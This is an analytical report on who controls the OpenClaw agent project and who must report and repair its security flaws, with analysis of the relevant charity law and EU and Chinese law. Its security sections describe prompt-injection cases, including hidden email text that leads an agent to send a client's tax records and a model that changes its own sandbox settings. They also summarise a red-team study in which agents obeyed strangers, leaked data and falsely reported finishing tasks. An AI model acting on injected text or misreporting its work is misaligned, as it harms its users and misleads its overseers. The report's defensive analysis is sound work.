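The best evidence about release rights is a roster of maintainers for 25 May, on a site under OpenClaw's name (OpenClaw, 2026). It isn't clear who runs the site, but an insider probably contributed to it, because it includes message counts from the maintainers' own chat channels. The roster covers 45 people and gives details of 23. Of those 23, only Steinberger has administrator rights, and only he and Vincent Koc, the foundation's chief architect, can make releases. An administrator can usually change other people's access, so Steinberger could probably remove Koc's release rights.

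According to the same site, Steinberger opened 148 of the 242 changes proposed that day. Two other OpenAI employees, Kevin Lin and Nik Pash, opened four between them, and Pash was in charge of the part of OpenClaw that connects to OpenAI's Codex software. Three Microsoft employees opened 25. OpenAI's share of the day's proposals is 63% if Steinberger's work is counted as OpenAI's, and below 2% if it is counted as the foundation's. Microsoft's share is about 10% either way. One day is a small sample, and the foundation may have changed people's access since its launch in July.

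Other evidence also points to Steinberger. In March, OpenClaw's guide for contributors listed him as "Benevolent Dictator", a half-joking title in open-source projects for a founder who has the last word. According to the notes for an interview that month with Dave Morin, who helped set up the foundation, Steinberger "retains directional control of the project" (This Week in Startups, *How the OpenClaw foundation bullet-proofed its future (w/Dave Morin)*, 2026). The launch statement in July described him as making the decisions, "especially the technical ones". These descriptions come from the project and its allies, who had good reason to play down his power if they wanted the foundation to look independent of his employer.

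Steinberger wrote on OpenClaw's blog in the spring that he now handles releases with Koc, a foundation employee, and that each release is "scripted, gated and signed off". If Koc can publish a version without him, the foundation could ship an urgent fix even if OpenAI told Steinberger to hold it back. The roster suggests that Koc can, but Steinberger doesn't explain in the post whether a release needs both of them.

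### Steinberger's two roles

Steinberger works at OpenAI. A few weeks after he joined, the journalist Heath (2026) met him at the company's headquarters, over lunch with the team that makes Codex. But the project usually describes him as working for the foundation. The May roster lists the foundation as his employer, and his author page on the project's blog, OpenClaw's *Peter Steinberger*, gives his title as "Clawfather, OpenClaw Foundation" and doesn't mention OpenAI.

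His own account of who employs him is confusing. In the spring post he wrote that releases were down to "me plus another OpenClaw Foundation employee", which, read literally, means he is a foundation employee too. But he also wrote there that he runs Claw Labs inside OpenAI, and the foundation's list of its first full-time staff leaves him out. The simplest explanation is that OpenAI pays him and the foundation gives him a title, but only the foundation's payroll could confirm that.

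The role of Claw Labs is also unclear. Steinberger and the foundation both describe its work as "shared product improvements", presumably ones useful to both OpenClaw and OpenAI's own products. Neither has published how many people work there, who sets its priorities, or whether its code goes through the same review as other contributors' code. Sending OpenClaw a few repairs a month would be generous sponsorship, but a team that planned OpenClaw's next version in OpenAI's offices would be much closer to running the project.

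Steinberger fairly clearly controls OpenClaw's technical direction, but it is much less clear that OpenAI controls him when he does so. Suppose OpenAI wants the installer to recommend its models first, and he thinks this would damage the project. If his contract leaves decisions about OpenClaw to him, he can refuse and keep his job. If it treats OpenClaw as ordinary work, a manager can insist. According to his February announcement, OpenAI promised him time for the project, but that doesn't show he has the authority to make such decisions.

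OpenAI might not need to give orders to influence OpenClaw. People whose pay and promotion depend on a company tend to know what it wants, and Steinberger may come to share the views of the OpenAI engineers he works with about what an agent should do. But he also has unusual bargaining power. He told Heath that he hadn't planned to work for any company, and if he left, OpenAI would quickly lose most of its influence over OpenClaw, so it has reason to be careful about pressuring him.

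A claim against OpenAI as his employer wouldn't require proof that the company gave him orders. Whether OpenAI controls the project or only influences it matters more for the broader claim that OpenAI runs the project and should answer for everything in it.

### The board

A nonprofit's directors have the final legal say over its money and staff, and normally over its assets. The foundation's directors could decide that Steinberger should no longer lead the project, although they might need his cooperation to take over his administrator rights.

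Morin is the only director whose name is easy to find. Some coverage of the launch called him the foundation's first external board member, while AI Engineer, a conference organiser, lists him as chairperson. He could be both, and the launch statement's signature, "Dave & Peter", suggests a senior role. He is probably the chair, but AI Engineer's profile isn't a corporate record.

Press coverage also mentioned a charter and a technical steering committee. The foundation doesn't appear to have published the charter, its bylaws, a list of its directors, the committee's membership or any conflict-of-interest policy. So it isn't publicly known whether Steinberger or anyone else from OpenAI has a vote, or who can appoint and remove directors.

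Other foundations disclose more. The Agentic AI Foundation's *Governing Board* lists directors' names and employers, including its chair, from Amazon Web Services. The Rust Foundation, which supports a programming language, publishes bylaws that let each top-tier corporate member elect one director. The bylaws of the OpenInfra Foundation, which looks after software for data centres, count a company as controlling another organisation if it owns more than half the votes that elect that organisation's board. By that standard, OpenAI's donations give it no control of the OpenClaw Foundation unless they come with votes. Steinberger's remark that the foundation has sponsors rather than owners implies that they don't.

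Anyone can request a US charity's application for tax exemption, and the charity must provide a copy, generally within 30 days if the request is in writing. The application normally lists the directors and includes the founding documents and any bylaws that existed at the time. The foundation's first annual return will also list its directors and show how many are independent and whether it has a conflict-of-interest policy.

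OpenAI's promise of independence is no better documented. Altman's February post, as quoted in The Decoder's *OpenClaw developer Peter Steinberger joins OpenAI to build AI agents*, promised support but didn't mention independence. That promise is known only from the project's own account. If OpenAI signed something more specific, neither side seems to have published it. A court would also struggle to enforce a commitment to support "stewardship", because it isn't obvious what would break it.

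### Donors and free computing

Sources differ on who pays for the foundation. Some early coverage described OpenAI as the only confirmed financial supporter. The launch statement names OpenAI, the University of Michigan, Offline Holdings and Lobster Computer Company as major donors. The repository's introductory page lists OpenAI, GitHub, NVIDIA, Vercel, Blacksmith and Convex as sponsors.

The lists may count different things, which would explain most of this conflict. According to the launch statement, Blacksmith provides machines for testing, while Vercel, Convex and GitHub provide infrastructure. The repository's list therefore seems to cover services as well as money, whereas the launch statement's list covers gifts to the foundation. The foundation is the better authority on its own donors, so OpenAI, the only organisation on both lists, probably wasn't the only donor by July.

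The University of Michigan has shown clear interest in OpenClaw. In April it opened an Institute for Agentic Computing for researchers and developers (University of Michigan, *U-M launches Institute for Agentic Computing*, 2026). Duraisamy (2026) recalls in *ClawCon, Peter Steinberger quotes, Why I am excited, New Institute, etc* that about 3,000 people came to an OpenClaw event in Ann Arbor the same month, where Steinberger called the institute "very visionary". The foundation says the university is its largest donor but gives no figures, and it is probably referring to gifts of money. If the foundation counted OpenAI's free computing at market prices, OpenAI might be the largest donor.

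Less is public about the other two donors. Morin founded the investment firm Offline Ventures, and the name of one donor, Offline Holdings, suggests a connection. If there is one, Morin, the foundation's probable chair, is linked to a large donor other than OpenAI. That would be slight evidence against control by OpenAI, but also a good reason to publish the conflict-of-interest policy.

OpenClaw seems to depend only modestly on OpenAI's technology. OpenAI's model is one of several that users can choose, and the project's own Discord bots send messages to both OpenAI and Anthropic. The maintainers check code with CodeQL and Semgrep as well as OpenAI's Codex Security. If OpenAI withdrew, existing copies of OpenClaw would still work with other companies' models.

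Losing OpenAI's support might hurt development more than the software itself. Nobody could write 148 proposed changes in a day by hand, so the project must use a great deal of computing on AI tools. OpenAI's support for inference (running the models) may cover much of that bill, but the foundation hasn't said how much it covers or what replacing it would cost. The support gives OpenAI little influence if another lab would gladly take over, but if replacing it would mean laying off half the engineers, the foundation would find it hard to refuse OpenAI anything important.

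Support for rival models is probably the best evidence of independence in the product itself, though it isn't conclusive. OpenAI may be happy for people to get used to agents on any model if it expects many of those users to switch to its own models later. Dropping Claude would also be conspicuous, so a company trying to steer the project would more likely ask for something small, like a better place in the set-up menu.

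### What US charity law requires

The foundation is a 501(c)(3) charity, which limits what it can do for OpenAI. None of its earnings may go to insiders, such as its founder or directors, beyond fair payment for work or goods. It must also serve the public, and any benefit to private interests, including those of outsiders, must be incidental.

The US Tax Court explained the rule about outsiders in *American Campaign Academy v. Commissioner* (1989). The academy trained people to work on political campaigns, and its graduates went to work overwhelmingly for Republican candidates. The court held that the academy served the party's private interests too much to qualify as a charity, even though the training was a legitimate kind of education and the court did not find that insiders had taken the academy's money.

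The OpenClaw foundation has a stronger case for keeping its tax exemption while OpenClaw's code is free to everyone and works with any lab's model. OpenAI benefits when OpenClaw users pay for its models, but Anthropic also benefits when they choose Claude, and Microsoft builds products on the same code. The foundation's case would be weaker if it gave OpenAI new versions early or made rivals' models work badly, and the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) could then revoke the exemption.

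Directors also owe the foundation a duty of loyalty. They must generally act in the charity's interests rather than their own or their employer's, though the details depend on the state where the foundation is incorporated. The duty doesn't stop an OpenAI employee from joining the board. But if the board were choosing whether to buy computing from OpenAI or a competitor, that employee would be expected to disclose the conflict and normally would not vote.

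The duty applies to directors and officers, and it isn't clear that Steinberger is either, since "Clawfather" is not a recognised corporate office. Employees owe some loyalty to their employer, so the person making OpenClaw's technical decisions could owe a legal duty of loyalty to OpenAI and little or none to the foundation, unless he holds a formal position there. Making him an officer of the foundation would give him a formal duty to it, but he would then have duties to two organisations whose interests sometimes differ.

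These rules won't help most victims of a faulty agent. The IRS polices the tax exemption, and state attorneys general usually enforce directors' duties to a charity. A person whose files have disappeared generally can't sue the foundation for favouring a donor.

### The public-support test

US tax law divides charities into public charities and private foundations. Private foundations usually depend on a few donors and face stricter rules. A charity funded mainly by donations can normally qualify as public if at least a third of its support over five years comes from the public. Gifts from any one person or company count toward that third only up to 2% of the charity's total support. Gifts from government bodies generally count in full, and this may apply to gifts from a public university such as Michigan.

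Suppose the foundation receives $20 million over five years, so that the cap is $400,000. All the sums here are invented.

| Donor | Gift | Counts as public support |
|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | $8 million | $8 million |
| OpenAI | $6 million | $400,000 |
| Two unrelated companies, $2 million each | $4 million | $800,000 |
| Thousands of small donors | $2 million | $2 million |
| **Total** | **$20 million** | **$11.2 million** |

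Public support is 56% of the total, so the foundation passes easily, mostly because the university's gift isn't capped as a company's would be. If the gift were capped, for example because a private donor had given the university the money specifically to pass on, public support would drop to $3.6 million, or 18%. The foundation would then have to rely on an alternative test, which a charity can pass with as little as 10% public support if other facts, such as a broadly representative board and regular public fundraising, show that it depends on the public.

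Passing the test would be little evidence of how much influence OpenAI has. In the same example, if OpenAI raised its gift from $6 million to $22.5 million, total support would be $36.5 million and the cap $730,000. Public support would be about $12.2 million, just over a third of the total, so the foundation would still pass with OpenAI providing 62% of its money. The calculation also generally leaves out donated services, so OpenAI's free computing and staff time probably wouldn't count.

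The test won't produce a meaningful result for years, because a new charity counts as public for its first five years if it can reasonably expect to meet the test, and has to show actual figures only from the sixth. The annual returns will include the calculation, but public copies normally leave out donors' names.

### Findings that would settle the question

Better evidence exists, mostly in private documents that a court could order the parties to produce.

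| Evidence | Would suggest control by OpenAI | Would suggest independence |
|---|---|---|
| Steinberger's contract | OpenAI can overrule him on OpenClaw | Decisions about OpenClaw are his or the foundation's |
| Bylaws | OpenAI can appoint or remove most directors | No donor can |
| Access to the code | Only OpenAI staff can authorise a release | Foundation staff can release without them |
| Trademark records | OpenAI, or someone acting for it, owns the name | The foundation owns it |
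| Accounts | The foundation couldn't replace OpenAI's support | It could survive without OpenAI |
| Claw Labs' plans | The team decides what goes into OpenClaw | It proposes changes that others can refuse |

The contract and the plans would matter most in a lawsuit over a particular decision, because they would show whose work it was. The bylaws matter more to somebody deciding whether to trust the project for the next five years. Control is likely to be divided. For instance, the foundation might own the name and choose its own directors while OpenAI employees design most of the next version.

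A record of a real disagreement would be better evidence than any of these documents. It would be fairly obvious who was in charge if the foundation had refused a change OpenAI asked for, or if Steinberger had dropped a feature he wanted after a call from his manager. No such dispute appears to have become public.

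## Who must report and repair security flaws

Whoever controls OpenClaw's releases decides how soon users get a fix for a security flaw. No general US law requires the developers of free software to fix anything, so most of this work follows a policy the project wrote itself. Some of the companies around OpenClaw have stricter duties. The EU has required manufacturers to report certain flaws to the authorities since September 2026, and China has had a broader rule since 2021.

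### From private report to CVE number

Under OpenClaw's security policy, anyone who finds a flaw should email the project and keep the flaw private until it is repaired. The project offers credit but sets no deadline for replying or repairing the flaw. Many researchers set their own deadline, often 90 days, then publish even if the flaw hasn't been repaired, which gives a slow project a reason to hurry.

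The maintainers triage the report, deciding whether it describes a real flaw and how serious it is. If they accept it, one of them writes a fix, unless the researcher has supplied one. Steinberger or Koc then releases a new version, and the project publishes an advisory on GitHub. An organisation authorised to issue CVE numbers adds the flaw to the public catalogue, usually with a severity score out of 10. GCVE's *CVE-2026-41404* (2026), for example, records a score of 8.8 for a mistake in how OpenClaw checked people's permissions.

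Flaws can be reported and repaired quickly. In late January, researchers at the security company DepthFirst found a flaw that let an attacker take over an agent after one click by its user. The project fixed it in version 2026.1.29, and public disclosure followed on 3 February, according to the University of Toronto's *OpenClaw vulnerability notification* (2026).

A repair may have to pass through other people before operators can install it. NixOS, a version of Linux, keeps a tracker whose entry for a flaw in OpenClaw versions before 2026.6.5 lists the project's advisory, a notice from the security company VulnCheck, and three people who package OpenClaw for NixOS users. *Constant patching*, from the German technology site heise, advises OpenClaw users to check for updates regularly, if not daily, because new ones arrive every few days. Few operators who aren't software specialists, such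 as accountants, will check that often. The project has since added a long-lived release channel for critical work, which lets cautious operators install repairs without taking every new feature.

The project had no security response team in January and February, according to *ASTELD* (Li, Shu and colleagues, 2026), and outsiders did much of the work of reporting and repairing flaws. Fort reported in *AISLE Becomes the #1 Source for OpenClaw Security Disclosures* that the security company AISLE's AI system had found 15 flaws in a couple of weeks and helped to repair them. That was about a fifth of the 73 disclosed by mid-February, though AISLE was also advertising its system. By spring, Steinberger described "an army of maintainers", most of them with day jobs, handling reports.

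### One trusted user per agent

During triage, the maintainers compare each report with a written account of who is supposed to trust whom. It assumes that anyone who can message an agent is allowed to use all of its powers. In May, OpenClaw's documentation described "one trusted operator boundary per gateway", modelled on a personal assistant with a single user. The current policy allows "a single operator or a mutually trusting team", which fits the project's turn towards companies.

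The wider wording could cause problems in workplaces. By default, an agent outside a sandbox can read every conversation on the same gateway, including other people's. An administrator can give colleagues different roles, but the developers describe these as "collaboration guardrails, not tenant isolation". If an employee got the agent to reveal what a manager had asked it about redundancies, the maintainers would probably close a report about it without acting. Few employers would say their staff all trust one another about redundancies, and the maintainers advise running separate gateways for people who don't trust one another.

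Nobody knows how to make a language model reliably ignore hidden instructions, so the maintainers have a practical reason to close reports of prompt injection that doesn't bypass a login, sandbox or other barrier. Polyakov, who offers a security tool for OpenClaw, told SecurityWeek that prompt injection is "an unsolved problem across the entire AI industry". The maintainers therefore ask operators, in the policy, to assume that an attacker can manipulate the model and to limit what it could do if that happened.

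In two advisories, the maintainers treated a model's ability to bypass protections on the operator's settings as a security flaw. In April they accepted a report that a prompt-injected model could change settings reserved for the operator, including the sandbox rules, and rated the flaw medium, according to GitLab's *GHSA-7jm2-g593-4qrc* (2026). In May they rated a related flaw high, reasoning that the model is "not a trusted principal" and could get past a barrier protecting the operator's settings, according to OSV's *GHSA-cwj3-vqpp-pmxr* (2026).

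Suppose instead that hidden text in an email causes an accountant's agent to send a client's tax records to a stranger. If the agent had permission to read the records and send email, it bypassed no security barrier. The maintainers would therefore close a report of the incident, even though the client might be worse off than someone whose agent had changed its own settings.

Researchers have learned to argue in the policy's terms. GitLab's database includes a report about a command that skipped a permission check. Its author explained point by point why the problem was in scope, and ended by arguing that it was "a missing check on an existing" boundary, not a request for a new one.

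### Objections to the exclusions

The policy's test is whether the people who can message an agent are trustworthy, but a trustworthy person's agent still reads strangers' web pages and emails. *Red-Teaming Agent Execution Contexts* (2026) makes this objection, noting that such material may be "attacker-controlled even when the user is not". It also cites a finding that 63% of OpenClaw installations connected to the internet lacked authentication. Those installations did not meet the policy's assumptions. The figure doesn't describe all users, though, because many copies run on home computers that outsiders can't reach.

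In *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems*, Eykholt, Kirat and colleagues (2026) examined OpenClaw's code as it stood in February. They argued that injected instructions could in theory lead the agent to switch off its protections, because it acts with its user's privileges and can access its own code and settings. They considered this a flaw in the design that patching a single bug wouldn't fix. They also found the permission rules hard to understand, since different rules apply to the whole system, an agent, a conversation and a tool. AI developers, they wrote, often leave security to users who "cannot fully assess the risks".

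Developers of proprietary software have this habit too. In 2025 Eykholt and colleagues, who work at IBM, tested a proprietary assistant that helps programmers repair bugs. Its developers held that anyone who asked it to review a problem was "consenting to any and all actions performed by the agent". The researchers showed that an attacker could hide instructions from the person giving this consent.

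Users and programmers also seem to worry about different things. *Then there is prompt injection, a malicious email,* (2026), a study of OpenClaw's security failures, attributed 35.3% of the weaknesses it classified to access and permissions and 16.7% to various kinds of injection. Within the injection group, Reddit posts mostly concerned prompt injection, while GitHub reports more often concerned ordinary failures to check input. Perhaps people have stopped reporting prompt injection to the project because it closes such reports. But GitHub also attracts programmers who can point to a faulty line of code, which would produce the same pattern.

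The exclusion makes sense for sorting reports, because a volunteer can't repair every company's language model. It is a poor guide to who should reduce the risk, because the developers still choose what an agent may do after it reads a stranger's text. OpenClaw's *Security* describes the defaults as conservative, which is fair for incoming messages. On most chat channels, an unknown sender gets a pairing code, and the agent doesn't process the message. Outgoing messages are less restricted, because an agent with access to messaging can by default send them across conversations and chat services. Asking the user before the agent sends a file to a new address wouldn't solve prompt injection, but it would prevent some of the harm.

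### 1,309 reports in 111 days

Steinberger published the project's figures on OpenClaw's blog in the spring. GitHub recorded 1,309 security advisories for the project between 10 January and 30 April, or about twelve a day. That count includes private reports that nobody had yet accepted.

| | All advisories | Rated critical |
|---|---|---|
| Total | 1,309 | 109 |
| Published | 535 (41%) | 14 (13%) |
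| Closed as invalid | 746 (57%) | 95 (87%) |
| Neither | 28 (2%) | 0 |

Steinberger blames the large number of invalid reports on people who want credit for finding a flaw and on AI tools that write convincing nonsense. He gives the example "the agent runs commands, therefore RCE". RCE, or remote code execution, means that a stranger can run programs on your machine, but OpenClaw is meant to run commands. Other projects have had the same trouble. In January the developers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, stopped paying for reports after too many turned out to be worthless.

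The figures partly support that complaint. The maintainers closed these reports under their own policy, so "invalid" can include both invented flaws and real dangers that the policy excludes. Steinberger doesn't say how many reports were of each kind. If a tenth of the 746 described prompt injection that could have leaked someone's files, the project would have rejected about 75 reports of real risks while following its own policy.

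Even so, 535 published advisories in under four months is a lot, and publishing them reflects well on the project's openness. *Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes* (2026) collected all those published from 31 January to 15 May, by which time there were 602. The paper could not match 130 of them (22%) to the code change that repaired the flaw. An integrator who wants to copy a repair into its own version therefore can't always find it, though the flaws may have been repaired and the links may only be missing from the database the paper used.

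Malicious skills need a different process because the maintainers remove them instead of repairing them. An early audit by Koi Security found 341 among 2,857 skills on ClawHub, and later reporting put the total at 1,184, according to Li and colleagues. Scanners now check uploaded skills, but they miss some malicious ones and flag some safe ones. In the month before Steinberger's post, the team closed more than 700 moderation issues, about 460 of which were appeals over skills that the automatic scan had wrongly flagged as suspicious.

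### *Agents of Chaos* and Steinberger's reply

The best-known criticism of OpenClaw's safety is *Agents of Chaos*, a study that Natalie Shapira and colleagues published in February. Twenty researchers spent two weeks trying to make six agents misbehave. The agents had email accounts, access to a shared Discord server, and the ability to run commands. Some obeyed people who weren't their owners, gave away private information, or damaged their own systems. Some also reported finishing tasks they hadn't finished.

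Steinberger accepted that the failures were ugly but objected to how the researchers presented them. He wrote that they had run the agents with broad access to commands, no sandbox, and "in sudo mode with disabled guardrails" (sudo mode gives an agent an administrator's powers). Readers could think that every user gets this set-up. The researchers later added a short acknowledgement that they had disabled guardrails, but the headlines left it out. Steinberger also argued that people who share an agent with somebody they don't trust share its powers too, and that this is how it was designed, "not a hidden auth bug".

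He is right that twenty people, some of them hostile, were using an agent meant for one. A new user's agent wouldn't answer most of them. But his complaint about the sandbox is weaker, because a standard installation doesn't use a sandbox either. The researchers added to the danger, but part of it was already present in the standard installation.

The study is therefore poor evidence about someone running OpenClaw alone at home, but better evidence about what happens if a company lets customers or a large staff message one agent. Such company use deserves more attention than it did in February because the project now promotes the software to companies.

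### The Trail of Bits audit

OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* (2026) describes a programme the company launched in June that sends security engineers to help free-software projects. Engineers from Trail of Bits, a security company, first agree with the maintainers on where to look. They search the code with OpenAI's models, then reproduce each suspected flaw by hand, discard duplicates and correct the severity ratings before the maintainers see anything. They also write repairs, but the maintainers decide which ones to use and how to disclose the flaws.

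OpenClaw took part and announced the results on its blog in September. ClawBeat's *OpenClaw Completes Security Audit* (2026), an AI-generated summary of the announcement, reports that the auditors confirmed 24 flaws, of which two were high severity, 16 medium, six low and none critical. It says the project repaired every issue it considered actionable, in version 2026.8.1 and in the long-lived version 2026.7.33.

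Many of the flaws had similar causes. Some arose when one agent passed a task to another and the limits on the first agent didn't apply to the second. In others, OpenClaw had several internal names for the same thing, or checked permission for one resource and then used a different one. The auditors also warned about tasks that run for hours. If an administrator withdraws someone's access, an agent already working for that person should stop.

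OpenClaw's result compares well with the programme as a whole. By Trail of Bits' running count, the engineers had reported 2,055 issues in 72 projects, and maintainers had accepted repairs for 472 (23%). Another 67% had no patch yet. Trail of Bits' *Introducing Patch the Planet* concluded after the first week that finding flaws had become the easy part, and that confirming and repairing them took most of the effort. OpenClaw's paid engineers probably helped it keep up with the reports.

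The absence of critical findings is less reassuring than it sounds, because engineers in the programme check each suspected flaw against the project's own description of what it protects. This is sensible, since maintainers would otherwise be overwhelmed by false alarms, but it means that an auditor who follows OpenClaw's policy won't count a prompt injection that crosses no barrier. The 24 flaws are failures to meet the project's own standard, and finding them doesn't resolve the objections to that standard.

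### Does free help create a duty to continue?

Under American law, a company that does safety work for somebody else can normally stop, as long as it doesn't leave people worse off than if it had never begun. An injured user might argue that OpenAI should have kept attending to OpenClaw's security because it once did, but this rule would normally let OpenAI stop on the same condition.

The terms of Patch the Planet make a continuing duty unlikely. Trail of Bits offers selected projects one week of an engineer's time, and OpenAI adds six months of ChatGPT Pro. A foundation that receives one week of help can't reasonably rely on getting a second week. A victim would have a stronger claim if an engineer's repair had introduced the flaw, because the engineer would have made the software worse. Even then, the maintainers would have chosen to accept the repair, and OpenAI wouldn't usually be liable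 for the mistakes of an engineer who works for Trail of Bits.

OpenAI's other help, including Codex Security and the work of Claw Labs, has no such end date. If the foundation had come to rely on this help and OpenAI quietly stopped providing it, a court might find that OpenAI should have given notice. A written agreement on what OpenAI scans, how often, and how it would end the arrangement would protect both sides, but neither has published one.

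### Reporting to the authorities in the EU

Since 11 September 2026, Article 14 of the Cyber Resilience Act has required manufacturers to report actively exploited flaws in their products and severe incidents affecting their products' security. A flaw is actively exploited if there is reliable evidence that a malicious person has used it against a system without the owner's permission. Severe incidents include break-ins that let an attacker insert harmful code into an update. The duty also covers products that were already on sale.

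Manufacturers report through a single online platform to a national response team and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency.

| | Actively exploited flaw | Severe incident |
|---|---|---|
| Early warning | Within 24 hours of becoming aware | Within 24 hours of becoming aware |
| Fuller notification | Within 72 hours of becoming aware | Within 72 hours of becoming aware |
| Final report | Within 14 days of a repair or workaround becoming available | Within a month of the fuller notification |

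The 24-hour and 72-hour periods start at the same moment and include weekends. Manufacturers must also tell affected users what they can do to protect themselves.

Most of the flaws counted in OpenClaw's figures would trigger none of this. A researcher who finds a flaw and reports it privately hasn't exploited it maliciously, and neither have the Trail of Bits auditors. The loss of Summer Yue's emails wouldn't count as the exploitation of a flaw either, because there was no attacker.

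Prompt injection could count as a vulnerability under the act, which defines the term broadly as a weakness that a cyber threat can exploit and makes no exception for weaknesses that developers consider part of the design. If criminals were using hidden instructions to steal files through an OpenClaw-based product, its manufacturer would be unwise to withhold a report just because OpenClaw's maintainers had closed a similar one. An authority might not accept the project's policy on what counts as a vulnerability.

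As a steward, the OpenClaw Foundation has narrower duties. Its engineers help write the code, so it would have to report exploited flaws. However, it must report severe incidents only if they affect the systems it provides for development. That limit is hard to apply because companies such as GitHub and Blacksmith run many of the machines that store and test the project's code, and the foundation could say that it doesn't provide those machines.

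The foundation may not have to report yet. Article 14 took effect early but mentions only manufacturers. Article 24 extends it to stewards but doesn't apply until 11 December 2027, so read literally, the act doesn't require stewards to report until then. The argument for a stricter reading is that lawmakers wanted early warning of attacks and had no reason to leave out widely used free software. The act allows voluntary reports, so the foundation could avoid the dispute by reporting now, which would take little effort.

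### An example from February 2027

Suppose a Dublin company sells an assistant based on OpenClaw. At 10:00 on Monday 1 February 2027, it confirms that a thief has used a flaw in the shared code to steal a customer's files. It tells the OpenClaw Foundation at 14:00. At 16:00, an OpenAI engineer who works on OpenClaw hears about it from a colleague. The foundation releases a fix on Friday, and the Dublin company delivers it to customers the following Monday.

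| | Dublin company | OpenClaw Foundation, if the duty already applies | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Becomes aware | Monday 1 February, 10:00 | Monday 1 February, 14:00 | Monday 1 February, 16:00 |
| Early warning due | Tuesday 2 February, 10:00 | Tuesday 2 February, 14:00 | None |
| Fuller notification due | Thursday 4 February, 10:00 | Thursday 4 February, 14:00 | None |
| Repair available | Monday 8 February | Friday 5 February | – |
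| Final report due | Monday 22 February | Friday 19 February | None |

If the Dublin company gave customers a workaround on 3 February by telling them how to switch off the faulty feature, the 14 days would start then and end on the 17th instead of the 22nd. The company must report the flaw even though it didn't write the code, because the flaw is in its product.

OpenAI has no deadline in the table because it neither sells this assistant nor holds the OpenClaw project. If it sold a product containing the flawed code, it would be a manufacturer with its own 24-hour deadline. Someone could also argue that OpenAI's sustained support makes it a second steward, but OpenAI would reply that its purpose is to develop and sell AI.

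Steinberger's two roles could change the foundation's reporting deadline. Suppose the OpenAI engineer had heard about the theft on Saturday evening and told him at once. Steinberger leads the project and has a title at the foundation, so an authority could say that the foundation knew on Saturday and that its early warning was due on Sunday. The foundation might answer that he heard the news as an OpenAI employee talking to a colleague. It would be better off with a rule that anyone who makes decisions for OpenClaw must pass on such news immediately, whoever employs them.

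### When OpenAI finds the flaw

If OpenAI's staff or models find a flaw that nobody is exploiting, no law appears to require the company to tell the foundation. But OpenAI made its own commitments in a June 2025 policy on flaws it finds in other people's software. Under that policy, its staff confirm the finding, report it privately to the software's maintainers, and generally withhold the details while a repair is under way. The policy sets no fixed deadline by default. This is easier on volunteer maintainers, but it leaves OpenAI with no set date for warning users if a repair never comes.

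Under Patch the Planet, the engineers disclose flaws through each project's usual channels and the maintainers stay in control. For most projects, this separates those who find flaws from those who decide what to do about them. At OpenClaw, the person with the most say over repairs works for OpenAI, which is also the finder. If OpenAI found an embarrassing flaw in a feature written by Steinberger's own team at the company, the same people could judge how serious it was, repair it and choose how much to publish. Nothing suggests that they have abused this position. As a simple safeguard, a foundation engineer with no tie to OpenAI could sign off on the severity of any flaw in OpenAI's contributions.

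In 2023, OpenAI opened a bug bounty that pays outsiders for reporting flaws in its own products and systems. A researcher who finds a flaw in OpenClaw's code should therefore report it to OpenClaw, whose policy offers credit and doesn't mention money.

For some problems, neither OpenClaw nor OpenAI might take responsibility. Suppose a researcher shows that an OpenAI model running in OpenClaw obeys hidden text much more often than rival models do. OpenClaw's maintainers would close the report because the text crossed no security barrier. OpenAI might say that the test depended on a harness it doesn't sell. An operator would want both to know, since the harness could limit the damage and OpenAI could train the model to resist. The obvious arrangement would be for the foundation to forward such reports to whichever company made the model, including Anthropic or Google.

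### Tencent's direct line and China's 48-hour rule

Steinberger calls the project's link with Tencent's security team a "direct vulnerability-sync line". A company of Tencent's size can find and repair a lot of flaws. Since the autumn, one of its tools has also helped check skills on ClawHub. But Chinese law governs what Tencent does with the flaws it learns about.

China's rules on vulnerabilities in network products took effect in September 2021. A company that provides such a product in China must report any flaw in it to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within two days of learning of it, even if nobody has exploited or repaired the flaw. The EU's rule covers only exploited flaws. Even so, while lawmakers were drafting it, some security experts objected that a government database of unrepaired flaws would attract spies and thieves.

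In 2023, Dakota Cary and Kristin Del Rosso reported for the Atlantic Council, a US research organisation, that the ministry shares these reports with a body belonging to China's Ministry of State Security, which runs foreign intelligence operations. The worry is that state hackers could use a flaw before anyone else has a repair. The ministry that receives the reports expects companies to comply, as its response to Alibaba's handling of the Log4j flaw in 2021 showed.

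Whether the rule applies to OpenClaw depends on what Tencent does with the code. If Tencent offers customers in China a product that contains it, a flaw in the shared code is also a flaw in Tencent's product. The two days would start when Tencent learns of the flaw, even if the foundation disclosed it in confidence. If Tencent only contributes to the project, it has a good argument that only the provider must report flaws, though the rules encourage anyone who discovers one to report it.

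The rules allow people to inform a product's own provider abroad, so Tencent's researchers may tell the OpenClaw Foundation about flaws they find. They generally may not tell other foreign organisations before a flaw is public, so Microsoft and NVIDIA would have to hear from the foundation. If the line only carries Tencent's discoveries to the project, it adds little risk, since Tencent already knew about them. The word "sync" suggests that information travels both ways, but neither side has published the terms. There is no public evidence that Tencent has passed an OpenClaw flaw to the Chinese government.

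The foundation could limit the risk by telling Tencent about flaws found by others less than two days before it releases the fix. Tencent would have time to prepare its own products, and its legal deadline for reporting the flaws would fall after everyone could update. This works only if Tencent doesn't report early and its staff haven't already seen the flaws some other way. Some of the maintainers Tencent supplies work on OpenClaw's security, so they may read researchers' reports on the day they arrive.

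## Whether a lab's safety rules cover code it sponsors

Fixing flaws in OpenClaw's code doesn't show how a language model will behave inside OpenClaw. OpenAI tests its models and its own agents before releasing them, partly under rules it wrote and partly because governments require it. Those rules mostly apply to models and to products that OpenAI releases, so they cover an OpenAI model wherever people use it but leave out most of OpenClaw's code, even code that OpenAI's staff wrote.

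### What the labs' own rules cover

OpenAI's most important safety rules are in its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which covers only severe harm. It defines this as harm that would kill or gravely injure thousands of people or cost the economy hundreds of billions of dollars. OpenAI tests for three abilities that could lead to such harm: helping to make biological or chemical weapons, carrying out cyberattacks, and speeding up AI research.

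Each ability has two thresholds, High and Critical. If a model reaches High, OpenAI must have good enough safeguards before releasing it. If it reaches Critical, OpenAI must also have them during development. The Safety Advisory Group, a group of senior staff, reviews the test results and makes a recommendation, and OpenAI's leadership decides.

The framework applies to "any new or updated deployment" that could plausibly reach a threshold, unless OpenAI has already dealt with the risks in an earlier report. OpenAI's examples include every frontier model "that we plan to deploy externally" and "any agentic system" that represents "a substantial increase in the capability frontier". A significant change in how people can use an existing model, such as a major new feature, also counts. In unclear cases, the Safety Advisory Group decides whether the framework applies.

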